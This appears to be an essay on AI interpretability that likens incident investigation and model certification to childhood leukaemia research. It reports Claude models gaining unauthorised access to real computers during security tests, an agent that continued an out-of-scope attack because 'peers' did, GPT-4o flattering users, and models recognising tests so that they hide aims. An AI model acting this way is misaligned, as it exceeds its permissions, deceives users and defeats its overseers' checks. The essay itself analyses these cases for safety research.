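Doctors treating childhood leukaemia in the 1960s did not know what caused it, but they had a patient with a definite illness and could see whether a drug worked. Investigators of an AI incident similarly have a record of what the model did. They can rerun the model on that record, change the activations they suspect were responsible, and see whether it behaves differently.

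Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. An investigator would want to know whether Claude believed the systems were simulated, because continuing after realising they were real would be much stronger evidence of misalignment. If Claude did believe they were simulated, the incident was mostly a failure of the test's organisers.

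This question has political consequences. According to Calvin's criticisms, as listed in Mowshowitz's article, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that statement. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

Finding incidents takes a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the four cases, which happened in January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. At one minute per record, a person would have needed about 77 working years to review them. The second search found no other cases as serious, but Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge the behaviour of others.

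Interpretability differs most from leukaemia research in how investigators know they have succeeded. If a child is still well five years after treatment, that is evidence that the treatment worked. An explanation of a model's behaviour can be convincing and still be wrong, and investigators can't find out by waiting. If they change an activation and the model makes a different choice, they know that the activation mattered, but not that they have described its meaning correctly. They can become more confident in an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do in related situations and checking the results.

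Investigators may also not need interpretability. In the Hugging Face case, they read one agent's written reasoning to learn why it had continued. In the part that VandeHei and Allen quote, the agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Potts makes a similar point about GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter its users excessively in 2025. OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced a circuit. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no example of interpretability making a model safer. Anthropic's study of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a few weeks later, came close to providing one.

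#### Certifying that a model has no hidden aims

To certify a model, a company would have to show that the model had no harmful aims, including kinds that nobody has thought of. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues only that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

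Combining several kinds of evidence is sensible, but it helps less if they fail in the same cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim and that a test finds 80 of them. A model that passes has a 20 in 920 chance of having a hidden aim, or about 2 per cent. If a second test also finds 80 per cent, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the chance for a model that passes both falls to 4 in 904, or about 0.4 per cent. But if both tests miss the same 20 models, perhaps because those models recognise when they are being tested, the chance stays at about 2 per cent.

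Researchers can measure how often a test succeeds only by trying it on faults they know about, most of which they planted themselves. If a tool found 20 out of 20 planted faults, its true failure rate on similar faults could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. The trial also wouldn't measure how well the tool finds kinds of faults that no one thought to plant.

The virus programme had the same difficulty, since its scientists could not tell a patient who had no virus from one whose virus their methods had missed. Their plan assumed that the virus stayed in the body. Certification likewise works only if a hidden aim leaves a recognisable pattern in a model's activations, even while the model behaves well.

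Interpretability has an advantage over the virus programme for childhood leukaemia. The virus might not have existed, whereas whatever makes a model misbehave must lie somewhere in its weights and the text it is given. This makes certification a better long-term prospect than the virus programme was. But the altered genes that drove those leukaemias were also in cells that doctors could put under a microscope in 1964. The doctors could not recognise them because nobody yet knew which genes to look for or what the normal versions did.

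For certification to be as ready as Apollo was, it would need something like the rocket equation, which let engineers calculate how much propellant a journey required and add a margin for error. Nobody can calculate such a margin for a model's hidden aims. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability to prepare for when those tests begin to fail, which he thinks is inevitable.
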